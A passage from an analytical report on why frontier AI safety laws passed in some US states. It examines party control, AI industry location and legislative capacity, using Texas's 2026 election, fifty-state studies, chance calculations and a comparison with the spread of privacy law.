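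Party control also does not easily explain why no Texas Democrat is known to have filed a frontier bill. Democrats held 62 of the 150 House seats in 2025, and any of those members could have introduced one. They could have used California's SB 1047 as a model, and Democrats in Illinois and Massachusetts filed frontier bills that year. Nathan Johnson, a Democratic senator from Dallas, instead filed two bills on automated accounts, one requiring social media companies to label them and the other banning their use to trick people into buying things.

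Texas had plenty of data centres, chip plants and offices, so the location explanation fits the state poorly if it counts those. It fits better if it counts only frontier researchers and the activists around them, whom Texas mostly lacked. But that narrower version again applies mainly to San Francisco.

Capriglione's contacts may explain more than either party control or the location of the AI industry. He worked with legislators focused on discrimination by high-risk AI, and he filed a bill on that subject. Doug Fiefia of Utah, also a Republican, worked with AI experts and child safety groups and filed a frontier bill. If Capriglione had spent 2024 talking to Wiener instead of Maroney, Texas might have had a very different bill, though perhaps one no more likely to pass.

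### Nathaniel Moran's federal bill

A Texas Republican did take up frontier AI in 2026, but in Congress. Representative Nathaniel Moran, whose district is in east Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June. GovTech's *Texas Republicans Push Federal AI Oversight Bills* describes the act as creating a federal system for reporting critical incidents involving advanced models. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced on 25 June, apparently the same one, that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities.

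Moran's district is not known for AI research and has no frontier developer. His bill is good evidence that a politician can worry about frontier models without being a Democrat or living near the people who build them. Another Texas Republican, Brian Babin, backed a bill to authorise a federal centre for AI security and innovation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for bills that would require frontier developers to follow a risk-management framework.

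But a federal bill is weak evidence of what Republicans would accept in a state law. Many oppose state AI laws because they want one national rule, and Moran's bill could fit that position. Incident reporting is also only one part of a frontier law, and one of the cheaper parts for companies. Not all Texas Republicans share Moran's view, either. Foxhall and Dey (2026) reported in *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* that Jodey Arrington, a Republican congressman from west Texas, stressed the need to beat China.

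### The election of November 2026

Republicans had controlled the governorship and both chambers in Texas since 2003. On 3 November 2026, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Abbott, and another Democrat, Vikki Goodwin, defeated Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick. Democrats also won the state House, but Republicans kept the Senate. CBS News' *Democrats win control of the Texas House from Republicans* gives the seat counts.

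| Office or chamber | Before the election | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | Republican | Democratic |
| Lieutenant governor | Republican | Democratic |
| House (150 seats) | 88 Republicans, 62 Democrats | 83 Democrats, 67 Republicans |
| Senate (31 seats) | Republican majority | 19 Republicans, 12 Democrats |

One of the 83 House seats is in doubt. Ericka Lomick, a Democrat from Tarrant County, won it after suspending her campaign over questions about whether she was eligible to serve, according to HPPR's *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave*. Democrats would have a comfortable majority even without her.

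The Senate is the larger obstacle to a Democratic AI agenda. The lieutenant governor presides over it and has usually had great influence on which bills advance. But much of that influence comes from the chamber's rules, and HPPR reported that Republicans were expected to consider limiting Goodwin's powers. Even if all 12 Democrats supported a frontier bill, it would need at least four Republican votes to pass if every senator voted.

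Texas has therefore moved from a Republican trifecta to divided government, but it still does not have the conditions under which California, New York and Illinois passed their laws.

Johnson, who had filed the two bills on automated accounts, won the race for attorney general, according to CBS News' *Did Texas turn blue in the 2026 midterms?* (2026). He will take over enforcement of HB 149 and can apply it more or less strictly, but he cannot make it a frontier law because it contains no duties on catastrophic risk for him to enforce.

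### Bills for the 2027 session

Legislators filed 1,262 bills and resolutions on 9 November, the first day of filing, according to FOX 4's *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*. Neither that report nor Marfa Public Radio's *Texas Democrats set sights on 2027 legislative session as bill filing begins* (2026) mentions a frontier bill among them, but news reports could easily omit one from so long a list. The session begins on 12 January, and members can file most bills until 12 March, so it is too early to conclude that there will be none.

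Many of the first bills concern data centres. At least five would repeal their sales tax exemption. The state first estimated the exemption's cost at $14.6 million for 2014 and 2015, and now estimates it at $3.3 billion for 2028 and 2029. HB 167, by the Democrat Trey Martinez Fischer, would let the 138 certified facilities keep the exemption until their terms expire. SB 293, by the Republican Joan Huffman, would, by her description, end it for them as soon as the law took effect. Other proposals would make large data centres report their water use, pay more of the cost of power lines or get a permit before construction.

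The parties agree in this area. By the evening of the first day, 23 of the 31 members of the new Senate had signed on to Huffman's bill. Only 12 members are Democrats, so at least 11 signatories are Republicans. Abbott had already paused state permits and grid approvals for new data centres while officials carried out an audit. Truthout's *Texas Democrats Take Aim at Data Centers, Flock Cameras and Immigration Enforcement* also reports signs of common ground.

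The industry's presence has thus produced legislation in Texas about the physical effects of data centres. Residents notice a data centre through their electricity bills, water supply and taxes, and legislators of both parties are responding to their complaints with bills on these subjects. San Francisco, which has researchers, got a bill on dangerous models. This difference supports a version of the location explanation in which the type of industry determines the type of bill.

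These bills also show that Texas Republicans will act against an industry they once courted. Legislators willing to take a large tax break away from data centre owners may also be willing to make a few of those owners' biggest tenants publish safety plans. But a frontier law lacks the immediate savings and voter appeal of repealing a tax break.

### Why the change of party is a useful test

The effect of party is hard to isolate by comparing different states. California and Texas differ in their governing party, but also in their industries, voters, legislatures and traditions of regulation. Comparing Texas before and after January 2027 removes many of these differences. The state will have the same data centres, chip plants and offices, an economy of about the same size and the same short legislative session, but a different party will hold the governorship and the House.

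If party control drives frontier legislation, a bill should appear in 2027 and pass the House with mostly Democratic votes. The Senate might still block it, so a House vote would be better evidence than whether Texas enacts a law. If a Democratic House shows no interest, the party explanation would look weaker, especially since members can now copy three enacted laws. A bill with both Republican and Democratic sponsors, like those on data centres, would suggest that concern about AI had grown in Texas regardless of which party was in charge.

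The test is imperfect, however, because the industry also changed between the two sessions, when SpaceX bought xAI. A frontier bill in 2027 would therefore follow both a change of party and the arrival of a developer's parent company. Musk also personally supported California's SB 1047, so xAI may not resist regulation as local employers are usually assumed to do.

Conditions outside Texas have also changed since 2025. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, OpenAI has endorsed one of them, and AI has become an important national issue. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A Republican House might also have considered a frontier bill under these conditions. Texas should therefore be compared with large states where the governing party did not change. If frontier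 bills become more common there too, party control would be a weaker explanation for one in Texas.

The new majority may have other priorities. Representative Christina Morales, who led the House Democrats' campaign, told The Texas Tribune that the first would be expanding Medicaid, repealing school vouchers and undoing immigration laws. Hinojosa can get a subject considered early by declaring it an emergency item, but because the Senate is hostile, she has reason to save this power for her main campaign promises. Legislators may also wait to see whether the new Congress passes a national law that preempts state ones. If Texas has no frontier bill by the March deadline, any of these could be the reason.

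### Other states that changed hands

Texas was part of a national shift. By the day after the election, Democrats had gained full control of at least five states where they had shared power, according to PBS News' *Democrats win full control of more state governments and the Texas House* (2026). In Wisconsin, they kept the governorship and won both chambers. In Nevada, they won the governorship and kept the legislature. In Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania, they kept the governorship and will control both chambers. Lau and colleagues later counted six new trifectas.

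Democrats also won governorships from Republicans in Georgia and Iowa. They took over the attorney general's office in both states and in Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Like New Mexico's Raúl Torrez, an attorney general can propose an AI bill or investigate a developer under existing consumer law, even where the other party controls the legislature.

Michigan may be a better test of the party explanation than Texas. It has no frontier developer, its legislators have already seen a frontier bill with an audit requirement, and Democrats will no longer need Republican votes to pass one. A Republican sponsored that bill, which will lapse when the current legislature ends, so someone will have to file a new one. If a Democrat does and the party passes it, Michigan will look much like Illinois. If Michigan Democrats ignore the subject, the Republican Senate in Texas will not fully explain any similar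 inaction by Texas Democrats.

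## What studies of all fifty states can and cannot show

Every state covered so far is unusual in some way, such as having a frontier law, a failed bill or a large AI industry. Several researchers have avoided this selection bias by comparing all fifty states to test whether party, wealth or legislative capacity correlates with AI legislation. But they grouped all kinds of AI bills together, and few measured the size of each state's AI industry.

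### Party, wealth and the number of bills

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that younger, richer and more Democratic states introduce more AI bills. The study used 385 bills from a Brookings tracker, with at least one from every state. It gives the period as the 2025 sessions in one place and as January 2023 to October 2025 in another.

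Their method, qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), suits small numbers of cases. It looks for combinations of factors that go with an outcome, whereas an ordinary regression estimates how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. The researcher first decides how far each state belongs to a set such as "wealthy states", then compares the combinations and drops any factor that makes no difference. If one state with many bills is young, rich and Democratic, and another is young, poor and Democratic, the researcher drops wealth and describes both as "young and Democratic". Several combinations can lead to the same outcome, and the combinations behind few bills need not be the reverse of those behind many.

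The study used five conditions: the age of the population, income per person, success in reducing poverty, the governor's party and the electorate's party leaning. It did not include the presence of the AI industry. States tended to have many bills if they had either a younger population and a Democratic-leaning electorate, or high income and a Democratic governor. They tended to have few bills if they had a Republican-leaning electorate, an older and poorer population, or an older population and a Republican governor.

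California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both descriptions of high activity. Only three of the six have frontier laws, and no other state does. The study is a worse guide to where legislators file frontier bills. Republicans filed them in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Michigan, all of which belong to groups with little AI legislation. The first three lean Republican, and Denford and colleagues place Michigan among the older, poorer states.

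The article also discusses only one of QCA's two usual measures, coverage, which is the share of an outcome that a combination accounts for. It does not discuss consistency, which is how reliably states with the combination have the outcome. High coverage shows that many active states are young and Democratic, but not whether young, Democratic states are usually active.

### Introducing a bill and passing one

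*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the introduction and adoption of AI bills separately. It covered 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law, and estimated how a state's chance of adopting an AI law in a given year varied with about fifteen factors, including unemployment, legislators' ideology and whether neighbouring states had acted.

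States with Democratic trifectas were more likely to adopt AI laws, but the evidence was weak. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if there were no real association, chance would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten. The analysis found no such association for introducing bills. This matches the history of frontier bills, which have been introduced in more kinds of states than have passed them. But with only 27 laws and so many factors, the model could easily miss a real effect or exaggerate a small one. Higher unemployment and inflation were associated with less AI legislation at both stages, and they predicted adoption more clearly than party did.

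The study had no variable for the AI industry. It did include each state's share of the national economy, partly because large states such as California and Texas had been centres of AI innovation. States with bigger economies were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws, but this result was again significant only at the 10 percent level. It could reflect the AI industry, market size or something else that large states share.

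Parinandi and colleagues also examined more than 1,700 votes by legislators in 32 roll calls. On bills that protected the public from misuse of AI, they estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8 percent chance of voting yes and a Republican 84 percent. They found no clear party difference on other AI bills, many of which promoted economic development. Frontier bills would belong in the first group, so they would probably show a party gap too. But most Republicans voted yes on the protective bills, as they did on the Illinois frontier bill. Final votes understate opposition, though, because leaders seldom schedule a vote they expect to lose.

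A follow-up study, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring the industry. It added an index of human capital, which includes education, patents and high-tech employment, and an index of local business conditions. But a state can score well on both without any AI developers, for example through its drug companies or aircraft makers.

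Bills tended not to pass in states with weak business conditions or low human capital, or in high-income states with Democratic-leaning electorates. The article suggests that powerful technology companies in those high-income states may persuade legislators to stall bills, which is the "protection" prediction. But it presents this as speculation, and the combination of conditions behind it includes only income and party leaning, not company influence. The same study found fewer failed bills where business conditions were strong.

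"Not passed" also includes bills still under consideration. In October 2025, 80 percent of the bills on transparency and trust were still active. A state with a slow legislature would therefore look much like one where the industry had blocked the bills.

The most direct evidence on industry comes from Kim's doctoral dissertation of August 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, which analysed more than 600 AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Kim found that bills were more likely to pass in states with more technology employment, which gives some support to the view that the industry's location affects whether bills pass. But most technology workers do not build frontier models, and the result does not show where the ideas for bills came from. Kim also found that bills were less likely to pass in states with larger economies, whereas Parinandi and colleagues found that such states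 were more likely to adopt AI laws.

Kim's strongest political finding was that bills did better when their sponsors belonged to the party that controlled both the legislature and the governorship. Scott Wiener in California and Doug Fiefia in Utah both had this advantage, but a model of state politics does not account for a president who opposes his own party's bill.

### The capacity of legislatures

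The standard measure of a legislature's capacity is the Squire index, which compares its pay, staff and days in session with those of Congress. *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) ranked 43 states on the index and compared the rankings with the states' 2023 and 2024 counts of AI bills. Professional legislatures under Democratic control, such as those of California, New York and Massachusetts, had some of the highest counts.

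Capacity and party overlap closely in the ranking. Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures, and Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional. This overlap makes the exceptions useful. Texas ranked 24th in professionalism but 7th in AI bills, and Virginia, under divided control, ranked 33rd in professionalism but 5th in bills. New Jersey, which was Democratic and had the sixth most professional legislature, ranked 13th in bills. Langehennig did not measure the AI industry. Texas and Virginia both have many data centres, but two states chosen because they do not fit the pattern are poor evidence that the industry's location affects the number of bills.

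The statistical studies' findings on capacity differ. Parinandi and colleagues found no association between professionalism and introducing AI bills, while Kim found that bills passed more often where institutional capacity was greater. Both findings could be right, since capacity may matter more for passing a bill than for introducing one.

Frontier bills fit that division fairly well. Utah has one of the least professional legislatures in Langehennig's ranking, but Fiefia could adapt California's text instead of writing his own. Pennsylvania has one of the most professional legislatures but no major frontier bill. Long sessions helped with passage. Illinois had months to merge several rival bills, and Massachusetts has kept its bill alive for nearly two years. A short session leaves less time to recover from a setback like the White House memo in Utah.

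Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, like Texas, had no regular session in 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). None of the four was under full Democratic control, so the legislative calendar alone made the link between Democratic control and that year's frontier AI laws look slightly stronger.

Legislative capacity does not fully explain which bills pass. Michigan's full-time legislature barely advanced its frontier bill, while the Tennessee House, which meets for only part of the year, passed a narrowed one with no votes against.

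### How AI became a partisan subject

The parties agreed more about AI before 2023. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. Sixty-five percent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 45 percent would have supported making companies assess the risks of certain AI products. Neither result differed significantly between the parties.

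Democrats and Republicans differed over how to regulate. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans also gave much more weight to private companies' views.

The researchers then studied how Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed AI rules between 2019 and 2022. Idaho's Republican legislature voted unanimously to open the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial to inspection, but only after the bill's supporters dropped a requirement to prove the software was free of bias. In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made employers report applicants' race. Colorado's rules on insurers' use of AI, which centred on racial discrimination, passed on a party-line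 vote.

In these cases, bills kept bipartisan support when they dealt with a new problem and used a mild tool such as disclosure, and lost it when they touched an old dispute. Most frontier bills meet both conditions, because catastrophic risk from AI is new and disclosure is their main tool. This explains the 8–0 committee vote in Utah and the 110–0 vote in the Illinois House better than a general Republican dislike of regulation does.

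The survey is weak evidence because only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part. The case studies cover only measures that passed, and Jacobson and colleagues did not compare states by the size of their AI industry. Party divisions over AI also change over time. Parinandi and colleagues found that by 2022, votes on AI divided the parties more than the average vote on other subjects, although they had been less divisive in earlier years.

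### How the studies treated the AI industry

| Study | Period | What it tried to explain | Result on party | Measure of the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denford and colleagues, January 2026 | 2025 sessions, or 2023 to 2025 | Number of bills introduced | More bills in Democratic-leaning states | None |
| Denford and colleagues, March 2026 | 2025 | Which bills passed, failed or stayed active | Mixed | Indirect: human capital and business conditions |
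| Parinandi and colleagues | 2018 to 2022 | Introduction, adoption and votes | Weak effect on adoption; clear gap in votes on protective bills | None; size of the economy only |
| Langehennig | 2023 to 2024 | Number of bills | More bills in professional, Democratic legislatures | None |
| Jacobson and colleagues | 2019 to 2022 | When AI divides the parties | Depends on the problem and the tool | None |
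| Kim | 2017 to 2025 | Which bills passed | Alignment with those in power matters | Technology employment |

None of these studies reports results for developers' headquarters, AI researchers, AI investment or technology media, so none can test the location explanation properly. Leaving the industry out can also make party look more important than it is. California, New York, Washington and Massachusetts are Democratic and rich, and they have many AI companies or investors. If the industry caused bills there, its effect would look like an effect of party or wealth in any study that didn't measure it.

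### Why findings about all AI bills transfer poorly

Frontier bills are a tiny part of what these studies counted. Gluck and colleagues put 2.9 percent of bills in the frontier category in 2025, or six or seven of the 210 they tracked, depending on how they counted bills that fit several categories. A separate category, "AI safety", held another 5.4 percent and included bills on safety testing and whistleblowers. Even if all of those were frontier bills, more than nine in ten AI bills would concern something else. The share is smaller among laws, since MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts only two frontier laws among 144 new AI laws.

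Frontier bills are too few to have much effect on each party's share of all the bills counted. Suppose that 11 of 385 bills, or 2.9 percent, are frontier bills, and that Democrats sponsor 75 percent of the rest. The Democratic share of the total would be about 76 percent if Democrats sponsored every frontier bill and about 73 percent if Republicans did, a difference of only three points.

Some of the studies include no frontier bills. The data in Parinandi and colleagues' study end in August 2022, about a year and a half before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Parinandi called the study "already dated" in an interview with Grossmann (*Making AI policy*, 2025). He also thought states were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem" instead of a massive risk, a description that fits most AI bills much better than it fits frontier bills.

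Democrats are more dominant in counts of AI bills than in counts of AI laws. Gluck and colleagues found that the Democratic share fell from three quarters of the bills introduced to 59.5 percent of those that passed. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that 62 percent of the AI bills signed that year came from states that Donald Trump had won in 2024. In its count, California and Illinois ranked first and second for active bills but 12th and 34th for signed ones. The count dates from September, before Newsom had finished signing that year's bills, so California's position probably improved. But Illinois passed the strictest frontier law less than a year after ranking 34th for AI laws in general.

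The subjects of the bills also vary by party, though the pattern depends on who classifies the bills. Preliminary results in UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, based on 1,116 bills from 2020 to 2025, show Democratic states concentrating on funding and economic development, and Republican and divided states on product safety. These results do not establish that frontier bills are a Republican cause.

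### Three laws among fifty states

The general studies provide little evidence about frontier laws, but one can calculate how often chance alone would produce the pattern of the three laws. There are 19,600 ways to choose three states from fifty. If 15 states have Democratic trifectas, 455 of those choices include only such states. Three states chosen at random would therefore all have Democratic trifectas 2.3 percent of the time.

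There were 15 Democratic trifectas in 2025, when the California and New York bills passed, and 16 in 2026, after Virginia joined them. Brennen's figure that 69 percent of Democratic trifectas had a new AI law is also consistent with 11 states out of 16. With 16 trifectas throughout, the chance that three states picked at random would all be Democratic trifectas is 560 in 19,600, or 2.9 percent. Using 15 for the first two laws and 16 for the third lowers the chance only slightly, to 2.5 percent.

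For location, suppose the host states are California, New York, Washington and Massachusetts. Two of the three laws are in this group. At least two would be in it in 280 of the 19,600 choices, or 1.4 percent, which is even lower than the figure for party. But this result depends heavily on which states count as hosts.

| States counted as hosts | Frontier laws there | Chance of at least that many |
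|---|---|---|
| California and Washington (headquarters in 2025) | 1 | 11.8% |
| California, Washington and Texas (headquarters after SpaceX bought xAI) | 1 | 17.3% |
| California and New York | 2 | 0.2% |
| California, New York, Washington and Massachusetts | 2 | 1.4% |
| The same four, with Texas and Virginia | 2 | 3.5% |
| The same six, with Illinois | 3 | 0.2% |
| Texas and Virginia (data centres) | 0 | 100% |

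Anyone who already knows where the laws passed can define an AI industry state in a way that makes location look decisive. Adding Illinois, because of Chicago's data centres and technology firms, cuts the probability of so close a match arising by chance from 3.5 percent to 0.2 percent. Counting only headquarters makes the pattern unremarkable. Party control is much harder to redefine, which favours the party explanation, but it is still one of many traits that someone could test after seeing the result. The three states are also among the six most populous, which would happen by chance only 0.1 percent of the time, so by this standard market size is a stronger explanation than either party or location.

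The lists also overlap, so each explanation makes the other's pattern much less surprising. All four states in the first version of the host list have Democratic trifectas. Of the 560 ways to place three laws in the 16 Democratic trifectas, 76 (14 percent) put at least two in these four states. So if party alone decided where frontier laws passed, and chance did the rest, the location pattern would still appear about one time in seven. Similarly, of the 280 ways to place three laws with at least two in the host states, 76 (27 percent) put all three in Democratic trifectas.

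A more basic problem is that both calculations treat the three laws as independent draws, but New York and Illinois copied much of their text from California. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) observes that states had already copied one another's technology bills with few changes. If the later laws would not have existed without the first, there was only one draw. The probability that a single law would be passed by chance in one of 15 trifectas is 30 percent, and the probability for one of the four host states is 8 percent.

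Separating filing from passage is more useful. Six of the 16 states with Democratic trifectas had a main frontier bill, compared with four of the other 34 states, so Democratic states were about three times as likely to have one. If three of those ten states passed laws at random, all three would be Democratic in 20 of the 120 possible combinations, or one in six. The numbers alone therefore give only weak evidence that party affects passage. The accounts from Illinois and Utah are much better evidence because they show who brought a bill forward and who stopped one.

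### What happened with privacy law

California also passed the first general consumer privacy law, in 2018. It gave residents the right to see the data companies held about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. The campaign for it began near the technology industry. Alastair Mactaggart, a Bay Area property developer, has said a conversation with a Google engineer first alarmed him. He paid for a ballot initiative, and legislators passed the law in exchange for his withdrawing the initiative. His story closely resembles Wiener's account of hearing about AI safety over dinner in San Francisco.

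By the end of 2021, Virginia and Colorado had passed general privacy laws too. All three states had Democratic trifectas when they acted. The same calculation, with 15 trifectas, would have given the same 2.3 percent, and someone could have concluded that passing a privacy law depended on Democratic control. But Utah passed one in March 2022, and Iowa, Indiana, Tennessee, Montana and Texas followed in 2023, all under Republican control.

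Nineteen states had such laws by the end of 2024, not counting Florida's narrower one. Ten had Democratic trifectas when they passed them. Eight had Republican governors and Republican legislative majorities, counting Nebraska's formally nonpartisan legislature, and Kentucky had a Republican legislature and a Democratic governor. Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, the three Republican states where frontier bills failed in 2026, are among the nineteen.

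Many of the later laws were weaker. Most states started from Virginia's version, which was easier on business than California's. Utah's original law did not let people correct their data, and Iowa gave companies 90 days to fix a violation before the state could penalise them. Democrats were part of the trend too. Vermont's Democratic legislature passed a privacy bill in 2026 that, as LexBlog (2026) reports, was friendlier to business than one that the Republican governor, Phil Scott, had vetoed in 2024. Texas's law is stronger in one respect because it has no minimum revenue test.

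This history suggests that location may matter most for the first law and much less for later ones, and that party control may affect which states follow early but not which follow eventually. If so, the lack of a Republican frontier law so far is only weak evidence that Republican states won't pass one. Privacy law took nearly four years to reach its first Republican state, and December 2026 was only 14 months after SB 53. Frontier law has spread faster than privacy law did, with two full laws following California's in those 14 months.

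There is good reason to doubt that frontier bills will follow the same pattern as privacy laws. California's privacy law gives rights only to Californians, so Texans gained rights when Texas passed its own. But a safety framework that a developer publishes for California is available to everyone, and tests that prevent an attack protect people in every state. A legislator in Iowa therefore has less to offer voters by copying a frontier law than by copying a privacy law, unless the bill adds something new, such as an audit requirement.

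Frontier AI bills are also harder than privacy laws to weaken without losing most of their effect, as Tennessee's narrowed bill shows. Republican states could adopt a privacy law with fewer rights and still give residents something useful. But SB 53 is already mostly a disclosure law, and a version with much less in it would barely change what developers do.

National politics differs too. Privacy law spread to Republican states between 2022 and 2024, under a Democratic president, so their legislators could support it without defying a leader of their own party, which the Republicans who sponsored frontier bills in 2026 could not do.
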